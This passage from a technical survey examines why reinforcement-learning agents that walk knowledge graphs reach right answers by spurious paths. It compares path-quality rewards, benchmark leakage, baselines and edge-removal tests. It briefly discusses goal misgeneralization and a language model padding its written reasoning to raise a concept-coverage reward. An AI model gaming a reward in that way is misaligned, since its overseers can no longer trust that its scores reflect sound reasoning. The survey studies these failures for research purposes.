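Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, count the shortcuts for an image of two bits, where the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The network can read 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each as either 01 or 10, without changing the label. That gives $2^4 = 16$ readings that always produce the correct label, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, only one shortcut remains, which flips both bits.

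Experiments in the 2023 paper support the theory. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor on every possible combination of bits in a three-bit version of this task. All the near-optimal models they examined had learned a shortcut, but none did when the networks had to process each bit separately. On real driving scenes, one predictor scored 71.4 out of 100 for its driving decisions but only 39.4 for the concepts behind them. Adding labelled concepts to its training raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the decision score to 68.2.

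Restricting a graph walker should also reduce the number of equally good policies. If the walker has to use one relation path for all queries of a type, that path must work for every source entity, which rules out most coincidences. A walker that can choose a different path for each entity has far more freedom. The restricted walker could still learn a shortcut that works for most entities.

Marconato and colleagues found that training on several tasks at once can remove shortcuts too. In a task with a few handwritten digits, one predictor got a concept score of 0.0 when it learned only their sum and 37.6 when it learned only their product. When it learned both, it scored 99.8, because a misreading of the digits that preserves the sum usually changes the product. MINERVA also trains one policy on many relations, but it probably gains less. The query relation is part of the policy's state,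 so the policy can use a sound path for nationality and a shortcut for manner of death without conflict.

In the driving example, the rules are right but the network misreads the scene, whereas a graph walker follows true facts and draws a bad inference from them. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) later studied a case closer to the graph walker's in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They extended the theory to models that learn their inference step as well as their concepts, and derived conditions under which the labels identify both. They found that existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

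The 2025 overview reports a more encouraging theorem for predictors with fixed rules. If the count leaves only the correct reading, and the rules always give a less certain prediction for a blend of two conflicting readings than for the better one alone, then any model that fits the labels perfectly has learned the right concepts. An equivalent guarantee for a graph walker would require training queries on which every unsound policy loses some reward. The manner-of-death graph has no such queries for the 70 people without a recorded cause.

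### Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization

A similar ambiguity occurs in imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. If the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the car can learn to brake when the light is on. It copies the recorded driver almost perfectly. On the road, however, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car fails to stop, and it would have driven better if the light had been hidden during training.

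This car had a correct action to copy at every moment, which is much more information than a graph walker gets from a terminal reward. So a signal at every step does not guarantee that an agent acts for the right reasons. But the car's mistake shows up as soon as it drives, because its actions change what it sees. De Haan and colleagues can therefore find the right causes by asking the expert about chosen situations or by running candidate policies and comparing their rewards. A graph walker's steps do not change the graph, and comparing rewards would favour the city path over the recorded cause whenever the agent had to pick one.

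In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. An agent that sought the coin and one that sought the end of the level would have earned the same reward in training.

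A graph walker that heads for the United States on every nationality query closely resembles Langosco and colleagues' agent, since it has learned to seek a common answer instead of the right one. Most spurious paths resemble that case less. The agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal, so it lost rewards in the new levels. A walker can reach the right answer by a path that doesn't justify it, and because its reward doesn't drop, the fault can't be detected from the reward.

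### Whether a dependable shortcut counts as evidence

For prediction alone, a rule that is right 80% of the time is good evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a death should also bet on natural causes. Marconato and colleagues likewise say in their overview that reasoning shortcuts are not an issue where people need only accurate, rule-abiding predictions.

As an explanation, though, the path through Los Angeles presents the city as a reason for the answer. It would be one if people there died of natural causes more often than people elsewhere. If the figure is 80% both in Los Angeles and elsewhere, knowing the city does not change the probability. The real basis for the answer is that most people die of natural causes, which is a fact about the whole graph that no single walk can express.

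The path also doesn't help a reader check the answer, because the agent would give the same kind of path for the 80 people it gets right and the 20 it gets wrong. A recorded heart attack, by contrast, supports the answer for one particular person.

Other shortcuts carry some evidence. One rule in Lv and colleagues' benchmark infers a person's cause of death from their spouse's, which might help a little because couples tend to share a home and habits. *MARS* (DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues, 2024) studied a stronger case in a graph of drugs, proteins and biological processes. Its agent had to predict which processes a drug causes, and it earned a bonus for reaching the answer by a plausible mechanism. In one such mechanism, cortisone acetate activates a receptor, which interacts with a protein involved in inflammation.

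Most of the recorded walks didn't earn the bonus. They went from the drug to a process it was known to cause, then to another drug that causes the same process, and then to another process that the second drug causes. This is reasonable evidence, since drugs that share one effect often share others, but it doesn't explain how the drug works. DeLong and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the graph without the inverse links that this route needs, and the MRR fell below 0.1. The mechanisms were still in the graph, but the agents had trouble finding them among tens of thousands of protein interactions.

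A shortcut also predicts well only while the graph stays much the same. Suppose someone adds the records of a war to the invented graph, and only 40% of the newly added people died naturally. The policy that always goes through the city would be right for 40% of them instead of 80%, while the path through a recorded cause would remain correct wherever it exists. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, engineers reuse the self-driving car's network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. Because the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the ambulance would drive on when there are people in the road.

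The drug agent's shortcut would fail differently, when the links it relies on are missing. DeLong and colleagues note that such patterns can help find new uses for approved drugs, whose effects are already in the graph. A compound that has not yet reached clinical trials has few or no such links, so the agent may not be able to take even the first step.

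## Scoring a path automatically and rewarding the score

Human annotators can't keep up with the many thousands of walks an agent takes in training, so Jiang and colleagues defined a score, path spuriousness (PS), that a program can compute from the graph alone. They built it into the reward so that two walks to the same right answer could receive different rewards.

### Counting where the same relations lead

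A spurious path reaches the right answer because it happens to pass through the right entities. With other entities in their place, the same relations would probably lead to a wrong answer. To compute PS, a program keeps the source entity and the order of the relations, follows every walk that fits them, and finds the share that end at a wrong answer. If $W$ is the set of these walks, including the original one, and $e_w$ is the last entity of walk $w$, then

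$$\text{PS} = 1 - \frac{|\{w \in W : (e_s, r_q, e_w) \in G\}|}{|W|}.$$

The toy graph with Tom and MIT gives these values:

| Path | Walks from Tom along the same relations | Right answers | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher path | Mary, MIT; Dave, the high school | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Friend path | John, MIT; Alice, Stanford | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Stranger path | Jerry, MIT; Jerry, Carnegie Mellon; Bob, Berkeley | 1 of 3 | 2/3 |

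(The paper's text swaps the labels of the teacher and stranger paths when it gives their scores, but its calculations are clear.)

PS is similar to rule confidence but covers a single source. The confidence of the teacher rule depends on everyone in the graph who has a teacher, while the PS of Tom's path depends only on Tom's teachers. PS can therefore distinguish between paths that follow the same rule, which the human benchmark can't do. For example, the rule that places a country in its neighbour's region has a PS of 0 for Paraguay, whose neighbours are all in South America, and 1/3 for Egypt if the graph lists Israel, Libya and Sudan as its neighbours.

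Missing facts distort the count. If Tom also studied at Stanford but the graph doesn't record it, the friend path looks worse than it is. For training, Jiang and colleagues therefore use a softer version that borrows Lin and colleagues' soft reward $R$, which is 1 for a recorded answer and an embedding model's plausibility score for any other. The reasonableness of a path is the average of this reward over all the walks:

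$$R_r = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} R(e_w).$$

If the embedding model gives 0.3 to every university that the graph doesn't list for Tom, the friend path's reasonableness rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and the stranger path's rises from 0.33 to 0.53. The correction makes up for gaps in the graph, but it also brings the two paths' scores closer together, because the plausibility score doesn't depend on how the agent reached the university.

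### Two rewards

A reasonable path can still end at a wrong answer, so Jiang and colleagues combine $R_r$ with the reward for the answer. They tried two combinations:

$$R_{\min} = \min(R, R_r), \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = \alpha R_r + (1 - \alpha) R.$$

Taking the minimum can only lower the reward. Leaving out the plausibility scores, a right answer earns 1 by the teacher path, 0.5 by the friend path and 0.33 by the stranger path, and a good path to a wrong answer earns nothing extra. The weighted sum is more lenient. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the stranger path earns 0.67, and a walk through Alice to Stanford, the wrong answer, earns 0.25. The weight $\alpha$ shrinks in steps during training, so the agent first learns to prefer reasonable paths and later concentrates on right answers. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.1, the stranger path earns 0.93.

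Rewarding the score reduces the advantage of an early lead but doesn't remove it, as the earlier two-path example shows. The spurious path, with a probability of 0.10, got ten times the push of the reasonable path, with a probability of 0.01, because both earned 1. If the spurious path earns 0.33 instead, its push is 0.029 against 0.0096, only three times as large. It also starts to lose probability once the agent's average reward passes 0.33. With the weighted sum at $\alpha = 0.1$, the ratio is back above nine.

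### Results on five graphs

For each test query, Jiang and colleagues computed the PS of the path by which an agent reached the right answer. They reported 1 minus the mean PS, so a higher score is better. The table gives these path scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | UMLS | Kinship | FB15K-237 | WN18RR | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 68.6 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 71.9 | 81.4 |
| MultiHop | 65.3 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 73.9 | 79.1 |
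| RARL | 64.5 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 74.0 | 81.4 |
| Minimum reward | 87.3 | 74.4 | 64.1 | 81.9 | 81.5 |
| Weighted sum | 71.3 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 81.4 | 78.1 |
| AMIE+ (rule miner) | 92.1 | 76.7 | 68.8 | 99.2 | 95.1 |

The minimum reward greatly improves the path score on every graph except NELL-995, with little loss of accuracy. Its MRR is 1 to 2 points below MultiHop's on UMLS, Kinship and FB15K-237, equal on WN18RR, and slightly higher on NELL-995. The weighted sum has the better MRR on four graphs but loses most of the gain in path score, except on WN18RR.

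These were also the first measurements of whether the early remedies reduce spurious paths, and the results are discouraging. MultiHop, which randomly blocks links during training (action dropout), scores below MINERVA, which was designed without dropout, on four of the five graphs.

That doesn't prove that dropout makes paths worse. MultiHop also has a soft reward, and it ranks the right answer first for 90.5% of UMLS queries, compared with 78.5% for MINERVA. If the additional queries it gets right have few good paths, they would lower its average. RARL, which learns from mined rules, is no better than MINERVA on UMLS, Kinship or FB15K-237. Its scores may be unreliable, though, because Bai and colleagues had no access to RARL's code and could not reproduce its published results.

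Jiang and colleagues included AMIE+ to check the metric. They reasoned that a program that answers only by mined rules should have reasonable paths, so a good metric should rank it first, and it ranked first on every graph. But the check is close to circular, because AMIE+ keeps only rules whose confidence is above a threshold, and rule confidence measures nearly the same thing as PS. AMIE+ also has to cover only the queries that its rules match. It had eight rules on NELL-995, and on FB15K-237 it placed the right answer in its top ten for 23.5% of queries, compared with 56.4% for MultiHop.

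### What happens during training

The most direct evidence that agents learn to take spurious paths comes from the training curves. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy and path score on validation queries throughout training. Early in MultiHop's training, its accuracy rose while its path score fell, most clearly on UMLS and Kinship, which means the agent reached more correct answers but by paths that justified them less well.

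Part of the fall in the average path score could come from the agent answering harder queries as it improves. If those queries have worse paths, the average falls even though no individual path has got worse. This can't explain the whole fall, because the agent trained on the minimum reward reached nearly the same accuracy, and its path score started higher and stayed level or rose.

The agent trained on the weighted sum showed both tendencies in one run. Its path score rose at first, while $\alpha$ was large, and then slowly declined as accuracy kept improving. RuleGuider showed the same pattern when its rule-only stage ended and the reward for answers returned.

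Jiang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and reasonableness improve together until an agent is fairly good, then begin to conflict. Their example is the rule that metals are solid, which is right for almost every metal but wrong for mercury. To get mercury right, an agent needs a less regular path. In one UMLS query, the agent with the minimum reward found a path with a reasonableness of 0.99 but ranked five other answers above the right one. MultiHop ranked the right answer first, using a path with a reasonableness of 0.05.

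Rewarding path quality somewhat early on seems to help an agent find answers too. In tests of 20 schedules for $\alpha$ on UMLS, accuracy peaked at intermediate settings. On WN18RR, path scores fell for MINERVA, MultiHop and the new agent as the permitted number of steps grew, but more slowly for the new agent.

### Perfect scores for bad paths

PS counts alternatives, so a path that has none gets a perfect score. Suppose the graph lists one dentist for Tom, and the dentist studied at MIT. The path from Tom to his dentist to MIT has a PS of 0, the same as the teacher path, and earns the full reward. Rule confidence would be low for this path, since few people study where their dentist did, but PS doesn't reflect this because it is calculated for Tom alone. The measure is therefore weakest on one-off, coincidental paths through entities with few links.

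How often this happens depends on the density of the graph. In Jiang and colleagues' version of NELL-995, entities have a mean of 1.6 links and a median of 1, so many paths have few or no alternatives. They suggest this is why the agents' scores there all fall between 77 and 82, and they name sparse graphs as a limit of the method. A score of 80 on NELL-995 is therefore not comparable to the same score on UMLS. If someone adds true facts to a sparse graph, the PS of a bad path can rise from 0 to nearly 1 even though the path is the same.

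PS also penalizes statistical shortcuts too little. In the invented graph where 80% of deaths are natural, one path predicts a person's manner of death from other people who died in the same city. For someone who died naturally, about a fifth of the walks end at a wrong answer, so PS is 0.2. That is much better than the friend path's 0.5, even though a friend's university is some evidence of where a person studied, while the city tells us nothing about how a person died. A path to nationality would score better still in a graph where nearly everyone is American.

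The UMLS path with a reasonableness of 0.99 may be a real example. Its reasoning is that a diagnostic reagent interacts with chemicals because it interacts with hazardous substances, which interact with chemicals. Interaction isn't transitive, but the path probably scores well because UMLS records so many kinds of substances as interacting with each other.

PS can also score a reasonable path too harshly. Annotators accepted the path from Bob Seger through Beethoven to the piano, but its PS is probably high, for the same reason that its rule confidence is probably low.

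Jiang and colleagues also got their best results from an agent trained on almost exactly the quantity they then measured. Its high score shows that the training worked, but an independent measure is needed to tell whether the paths became better explanations.

### Rewarding similarity

Huang and colleagues took another approach in SCE, short for semantic consistency enhanced reinforcement learning. They assume that the facts along a good path resemble the fact it is supposed to support. Studying under someone and working at a university have more to do with being educated there than friendship and a visit do. SCE measures this with embeddings, in four parts:

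- the similarity between each relation on the path and the query relation;
- the share of steps at which the relations get closer to one that would lead straight from the source to the answer;
- the similarity between each intermediate entity and the answer;
- the share of steps at which the entities get closer to where the source and query relation together point.

The second and fourth parts borrow an idea from TransE, an early embedding model in which the vector of the source plus the vector of the relation should land near the vector of the target. A weighted average of all four gives the consistency score $SC$, between 0 and 1, and the reward is

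$$R_{\text{SCE}} = R\,(1 + SC),$$

where $R$ is again the soft reward for the answer. A right answer therefore earns between 1 and 2. Most paths will fall in a narrower range, because the similarity parts rescale the cosine so that two unrelated vectors get 0.5 and not 0.

Huang and colleagues report $SC$ scores for two paths about the European Union's relations with Bangladesh. The path through Austria and Pakistan, which annotators rated at the top of the scale, scores 0.96, and the path through Hungary and Slovakia, which they rated at the bottom, scores 0.53. With these scores, the spurious path in the two-path example would earn 1.53 and the reasonable one 1.96. The spurious path's push would still be about 7.6 times as large, so this is a weaker correction than the minimum reward.

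The method also favours paths whose relations resemble the query relation. The Austria path doesn't establish its conclusion, but it gets 0.99 on the half of the score that measures this resemblance, because it uses the relation for diplomatic ties twice and that relation is nearly identical to the query relation. A path that copies the answer from another entity always ends with the query relation, whether or not that entity is relevant, so the path that gives Chuck Connors the manner of death of someone else in Los Angeles would probably benefit in the same way.

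In a larger comparison, Huang and colleagues computed the four parts of the score for thousands of annotated paths. On average, the relation parts separated fully reasonable paths from the rest, but the entity parts did not. High values of the fourth part were more common among the less reasonable paths. Yet the weights they chose for WD15K, the graph of the human benchmark, give 70% of the score to the entity parts, including 49% to the fourth part.

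SCE's accuracy is slightly better than MultiHop's on all five graphs they tested, with a Hits@1 of 43.1 against 41.1 on WD15K, for instance.

SCE's clearest advantage over PS is speed. PS requires a search for every alternative walk, and the worst-case running time of that search grows exponentially with path length. In Huang and colleagues' tests on FB15K-237, one pass through the training data took 1,817 seconds for MultiHop, 1,967 for SCE and 10,404 for the PS-trained agent. On WD15K the times were 956, 1,120 and 13,663 seconds, so training with PS took about 14 times as long as training MultiHop. The extra time goes into the search. Huang and colleagues attribute it to external rules, but PS uses none.

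Jiang and colleagues reported that a full training run on FB15K-237 took 20 hours. Bai and colleagues needed about as long, 19.5 hours, to train plain MultiHop on the same graph, but the two teams used different hardware.

### The human benchmark again

Huang and colleagues then ran the PS-trained agent, MultiHop and SCE on the human-annotated benchmark of Lv and colleagues, a test that the evaluation of PS had lacked. The table gives path recall (PR), local interpretability (LI) and their product (GI). LI is the average human-based score of a model's paths.

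| Model | PR | LI | GI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLP | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| MultiHop | 81.5 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| PS-trained agent | 88.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| SCE | 89.8 | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| SCE without entity parts | 88.2 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| SCE without relation parts | 88.7 | 10.9 | 9.6 |

At face value, training on PS improved the average path by 0.1 points. On Jiang and colleagues' measure, the minimum reward had gained 22 points over MultiHop on UMLS and 13.5 on FB15K-237, which is closely related to WD15K. Huang and colleagues don't specify which of the two rewards they used, but their accuracy figures for the agent on UMLS and Kinship are closest to those for the minimum reward. The graphs differ, and neither team measured PS on WD15K, so the training may not have lowered PS there.

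SCE did a little better, but removing either half of its score left LI unchanged or slightly higher. If semantic consistency made the paths more reasonable, removing half of the score should have lowered LI.

All of this depends on figures that disagree with those in the original study. In 2021, Lv and colleagues gave MultiHop an LI of 27.0 to 30.6 on the same benchmark, about three times the 9.4 that Huang and colleagues found. A path drawn at random from the benchmark would score roughly 20, so an LI of 9.4 would also mean that MultiHop chooses paths much worse than chance. When Lv and colleagues had annotators read MultiHop's actual paths, the results agreed with the higher figures.

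How well the agents were trained is unlikely to be the cause. Huang and colleagues' MultiHop was more accurate than the 2021 version with the same embedding model (Hits@1 of 41.1 against 24.3), but LI barely changed with accuracy in the 2021 results.

Another candidate is Huang and colleagues' precaution against leaks. They write that they remove all triples with the query relation or its inverse during reasoning. This would rule out many paths that annotators liked, including Bob Seger's, which depends on another pianist's instrument. But removing that many triples should also have hurt accuracy badly, and their MultiHop scores 90.2 on UMLS, almost the same as the 90.5 that Jiang and colleagues report without mentioning this step.

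The closest match is with the 2021 scores that used the confidence of AnyBURL's rules in place of human judgements. There, MultiHop with the same embedding model had a GI of 8.9 and a PR of 91.2, which implies an LI of 9.8. This is a guess, but Huang and colleagues may have used the mined-rule scores by mistake, or treated every path they couldn't match to an annotated rule as unreasonable. They describe the scores as human-assigned, and their row for NeuralLP is identical to the human-scored one from 2021, though they may have copied it.

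If the guess is right, the rerun provides little evidence about human judgement. It would still count against PS, because rule confidence is closely related to PS, so an agent trained to lower PS should have scored well on rule confidence. No one has yet shown that an agent trained on PS produces paths that people find more reasonable.

### Rare entities, preferences and mentions

Later scores use other signs of a good path instead of counting alternatives. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita, 2025) presents REx, a system that searches for reasons why an existing drug might treat another disease and rewards paths through rare entities. The paper's example of a useless reason is that sunitinib treats renal cancer because it is an anticancer drug, such drugs treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer. Every step is true, but the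 explanation is too general to be of scientific interest.

REx measures how specific an entity $v$ is by its information content,

$$IC(v) = -\log\frac{\deg(v)}{|G|},$$

where $\deg(v)$ is the number of triples that contain the entity and $|G|$ is the number in the graph. In a graph of 100,000 triples, an entity that appears in 10,000 of them has an information content of 2.3, and one that appears in 10 has 9.2. The reward for a path that reaches the target is the average information content along it, and any other path earns 0. This works directly against hubs, which make it easy to reach an answer by accident. Tom's stranger path would earn less for passing through the United States. His dentist would earn more, since rare entities are not necessarily relevant ones.

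On Hetionet, a graph of drugs, genes and diseases, REx had an MRR of 0.427, compared with 0.370 for MINERVA and 0.392 for REx without the specificity term. But the gain from the specificity term depended on a refinement that groups similar entities and counts each type of relation separately. With the plain formula above, MRR was 0.391, no better than without the term. On PrimeKG, another medical graph, the term made no difference to MRR. Many of the paths REx found there were only chains of drugs and the diseases they treat, similar to the shortcut that DeLong and colleagues' drug agent learned.

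Two life-science graduates compared ten of REx's explanations with MINERVA's and preferred REx's overall in every comparison. But REx also merges several paths into one explanation and adds background classes from medical vocabularies, so the ratings don't show how much the reward contributed.

A reward can also come from people's preferences. Wehner, Bahr and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Path-based Link Prediction with Human Understanding of Valid Reasoning*, introduced a system called LiEr, which Wehner (2026) describes at length in the thesis *Explainable and Interactive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*. A user sees two paths and picks the better one. For example, Hungary is in Europe because it is in Central Europe, and not because it consumes pepper from Europe. Several neural networks learn a reward $\hat{R}$ from these choices by fitting the probability that the user prefers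 path $w_1$ to path $w_2$:

$$P(w_1 \succ w_2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(w_1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(w_1)} + e^{\hat{R}(w_2)}}.$$

To save the user's time, LiEr asks about the paths on which the networks disagree most. The agent then trains on the learned reward.

On the hardest task of the small Countries benchmark, which takes three steps to solve, LiEr had an MRR of 0.85 and MINERVA 0.49. Wehner also measured how high each model ranked its first valid path, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and LiEr scored 0.88 and MINERVA 0.33. NeuralLP scored 1.00 for validity on this task but had an MRR of only 0.05. It used two-step patterns that are sound but don't reach the answer, so a path score used alone can mislead, as accuracy can.

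In these tests, Wehner replaced human users with a program that favored paths matching templates of valid paths, which Wehner had written for each relation. The same templates defined which paths counted as valid in the evaluation, so LiEr, like the PS-trained agent, did well on the standard it had trained on. Templates are easy to write for the location of a country, but for manner of death the graph may contain no valid path, and it isn't clear what a user should prefer or a template should match.

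Some recent scores for language models avoid the problem by starting from a path already known to be right. *Reward on Path* (2026) learns to score paths for question answering. In one of its examples, the annotated path runs from a newspaper to the region where it circulates and then to the languages spoken there. The learned score ranks this path first, while an earlier method preferred a shortcut.

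*Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) and *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) both reward a model for the share of the known path's concepts that appear in its written reasoning, if the final answer is right. The neuroscience system also requires at least two matches and lowers the reward for repetitive text, presumably to stop a model from padding its reasoning to raise its score. But this kind of score only checks which concepts are mentioned, not how the reasoning connects them. A model that wrote "Mary once praised MIT, so Tom studied there" would name everything on the teacher path and get full marks for coverage.

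## Testing whether a trained policy relies on a shortcut

Path spuriousness and human ratings assess the paths a policy produces. Researchers can also test the policy directly by hiding part of its input or changing the graph, then checking whether its answers change as they should. Accuracy on a standard test can't replace these experiments, because the shortcuts that earn reward in training often raise test accuracy too.

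### What a random split hides

Most benchmarks divide a graph's triples at random into training, development and test sets. If Tom studied at two universities, one of those facts may be in the training set and the other in the test set. The query (Tom, educatedAt, ?) then occurs in both sets with different answers, and Lin and colleagues call it a seen query. A policy that memorised a route for Tom during training can reuse it during testing.

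They counted the seen queries in their development sets and scored their full system on seen and unseen queries separately (MRR, out of 100).

| Graph | Share of seen queries | MRR on seen queries | MRR on unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 97.2% | 73.1 | 68.5 |
| Kinship | 96.8% | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| FB15K-237 | 76.1% | 28.3 | 70.9 |
| WN18RR | 41.8% | 60.8 | 31.5 |
| NELL-995 | 15.3% | 40.4 | 85.5 |

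On FB15K-237 and NELL-995, the system did far worse on seen queries, probably because a seen query has several answers by definition, and relations with many answers can be hard. Hidden test answers that count as errors explain only a little of the gap. Scoring against the complete graph raised the overall FB15K-237 result by 3.6 points, and even if all of that gain belonged to seen queries, their score would rise only to about 33. The first column therefore shows the share of queries on which memorising the source could help, but not how often it did.

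Two older benchmarks, FB15k (the larger Freebase extract from which FB15K-237 comes) and WN18 (the equivalent for WN18RR), had a worse problem. *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (Toutanova and Chen, 2015) reported that 80.9% of FB15k's test triples and 94.0% of WN18's joined two entities that were already directly linked in the training graph. Often the link was the same fact in reverse. For example, *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017), which introduced ConvE, notes that the test triple (feline, hyponym, cat) follows from the training triple (cat, hypernym, feline).

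The ConvE paper measures the effect of inverse relations on benchmark scores with a single-rule baseline. The baseline finds pairs of relations that are almost always inverses of each other, answers by reversing a training triple, and guesses at random if there is none to reverse. This "inverse model" had a Hits@1 of 95.3% on WN18 and 65.8% on FB15k, ahead of ConvE's 93.5% and 55.8%. A policy that walks the graph can do the same by following one edge backward. That edge is a good reason for the answer, so the path isn't spurious, but a high score earned this way doesn't show that the policy can make longer inferences.

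Toutanova and Chen built FB15K-237 from the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k. They treated relations as duplicates if they shared at least 97% of their entity pairs, in the same or reverse order, and kept one from each set of duplicates, which left 237 relations. They also removed every development and test triple whose two entities were directly linked in the training set. The inverse model's MRR on FB15K-237 is only 0.010.

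The same procedure produced WN18RR from WN18 but left in symmetric relations such as "similar to", where the fact that A is similar to B reveals that B is similar to A. The inverse model still has a Hits@1 of 35% on WN18RR, compared with about 41% for MINERVA and M-Walk. In *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings*, Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021) found that excluding test predictions for symmetric relations lowered the Hits@1 of the rule miner AnyBURL from 45.8% to 18.4%.

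### Baselines that see half the query

One useful control is a baseline that ignores the query's source entity and always gives the relation's most common answer in the training graph. If a policy does no better than this baseline, its accuracy is not evidence that it uses the source entity.

Toutanova and Chen tested a model that learns only how often each entity fills each position of a relation. Its MRR on FB15K-237 was 23.5, against 26.6 for their best embedding model. On WN18, where most words are the answer to only a few queries, it scored 2.9. MINERVA's 29.3 on FB15K-237 looks less impressive beside the 23.5, but the comparison is loose because Toutanova and Chen's models chose only among entities of a suitable type and also had to predict sources from targets.

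An average score can hide a relation for which the policy has learned only the most common answer. Rossi and colleagues found that in FB15K-237, the US dollar is the answer for 1,164 of the 1,210 training facts and 146 of the 151 test facts about the currency of a film's budget. The models they tested got all 146 of those test facts right and the other five wrong. Their Hits@1 for that relation would be 97%, the same as a baseline that always predicts the dollar.

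They then looked for such cases systematically, using three definitions:

- one answer accounts for more than 75% of the relation's training facts;
- more than half of the entities that have the relation share one answer among others, as when most people in the graph speak English whatever else they speak;
- the same two entities already have a link of another kind that accompanies the relation more than half the time.

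On FB15K-237, 9.8% of test predictions met at least one definition. Leaving them out lowered AnyBURL's Hits@1 from 26.9% to 20.1%, so AnyBURL must have been right on about 89% of the removed predictions, which made up a third of its correct answers. The score of ComplEx, an embedding model, fell by almost exactly the same amount. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the data and not in any one technique. They did not test a reinforcement-learning walker, but AnyBURL also answers by following relation paths.

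A policy can fail on uncommon answers without having taken a shortcut. The graph may not contain the facts needed to infer those answers, and Rossi and colleagues worry that even people could not predict many of the remaining test facts. The common-answer baseline also doesn't detect one-off coincidences, because they lead to a different answer for each source.

The opposite control hides the query relation $r_q$. For a graph walker, this means replacing $r_q$ in the state with the same vector for every query, retraining, and comparing the two policies. If the policy trained without $r_q$ does nearly as well, success on the benchmark doesn't require knowing which relation is being queried.

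Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, used a blind baseline that needs no training, Personalized PageRank. Imagine a walker that follows links at random, whatever their labels, and jumps back to the source with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The baseline ranks entities by how often this walker visits them:

$$\text{PPR}_s = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)^k\, W^k x_s,$$

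where $x_s$ places the walker at the source and $W$ moves it one random step. Longer walks get less weight, so nearby entities score higher.

The blind baseline put the right answer in the top ten for only 2.7% of queries on the ordinary FB15K-237, but for 46.2% on WN18RR. The WN18RR result is not far below the 51.3% that Lin and colleagues list for MINERVA, so much of that dataset is solvable by proximity alone. But a blind baseline can't expose a policy that answers "United States" to every nationality query, because that shortcut depends on the query's relation, which the baseline doesn't use.

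### Removing an edge from the path

If a path produced the policy's answer, deleting one of its links should affect that answer. The test keeps the trained policy's parameters fixed. The tester records the policy's answer and top path for a query, deletes a link on that path along with its inverse, and runs the query again. The tester then repeats the procedure with a random link for comparison.

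If the policy reaches the same answer by another route after an edge is removed, the original path was not necessary. This may not be a problem, since a fact can have several good reasons, so the evaluator needs to check whether the new path is a good one. If the answer disappears, the policy did depend on the link, but the link may still be irrelevant. For example, deleting Jerry's visit to MIT destroys the stranger path from Tom to MIT, just as deleting Mary's job there destroys the teacher path. Edge removal therefore tests whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the system depended on, but not whether the explanation is good.

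The most detailed recent test of this kind covers question answering, where systems receive a question in ordinary language and a piece of a graph. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on the same 1,050 questions before and after deleting up to 30% of the graph's links. Four were plain language models that read the triples as text, and the others were trained graph models, prompting methods and language-model agents. The paper measures accuracy by F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds.

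| Links removed | Change in F1, from worst to best system |
|---|---|
| At or near the answer | −21.3 to −10.3 |
| At random | −12.1 to −1.9 |
| The most frequent relations first | −11.2 to +5.2 |
| At the source, not touching the answer | −4.2 to +24.1 |

In the last row, one trained model, NSM, improved by 24.1 points. This is surprising because losing the first step should hurt a system that walks from the source to the answer as much as losing the last. Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that the graphs may include extra links around the source that no correct path needs, so deleting them removes distractions. The result could also mean that these systems skip the start of the chain and pick a likely-looking entity near the end. Wang and colleagues warn against treating any single drop in score as a measure of reasoning.

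The effect of removing links also depends on how much alternative evidence remains. Removing links near the answer lowered the scores of the four plain language models by 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 points on the largest, where more routes were left. A policy tested on a dense graph may therefore look robust only because it has other routes available.

A language model may still answer correctly after a link is deleted because it remembers the answer from training. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) compares systems on complete graphs and on graphs missing 40% of their triples. It also tests a model with no graph, but cautions that this model's accuracy alone can neither confirm nor rule out memorisation. Some systems write a replacement for the missing link. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proposes checking each replacement against the deleted fact and also looking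 for a source passage that supports it. A replacement can match the deleted fact but have no supporting passage, in which case the system may have guessed the link, just as a policy can guess an answer.

### Relabelling and rewiring the whole graph

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained each model on the original graph, froze the model, and tested it again after altering every edge of the graph at once. They reasoned that if a model used the graph as a person would, a graph that made no sense to people should ruin its performance.

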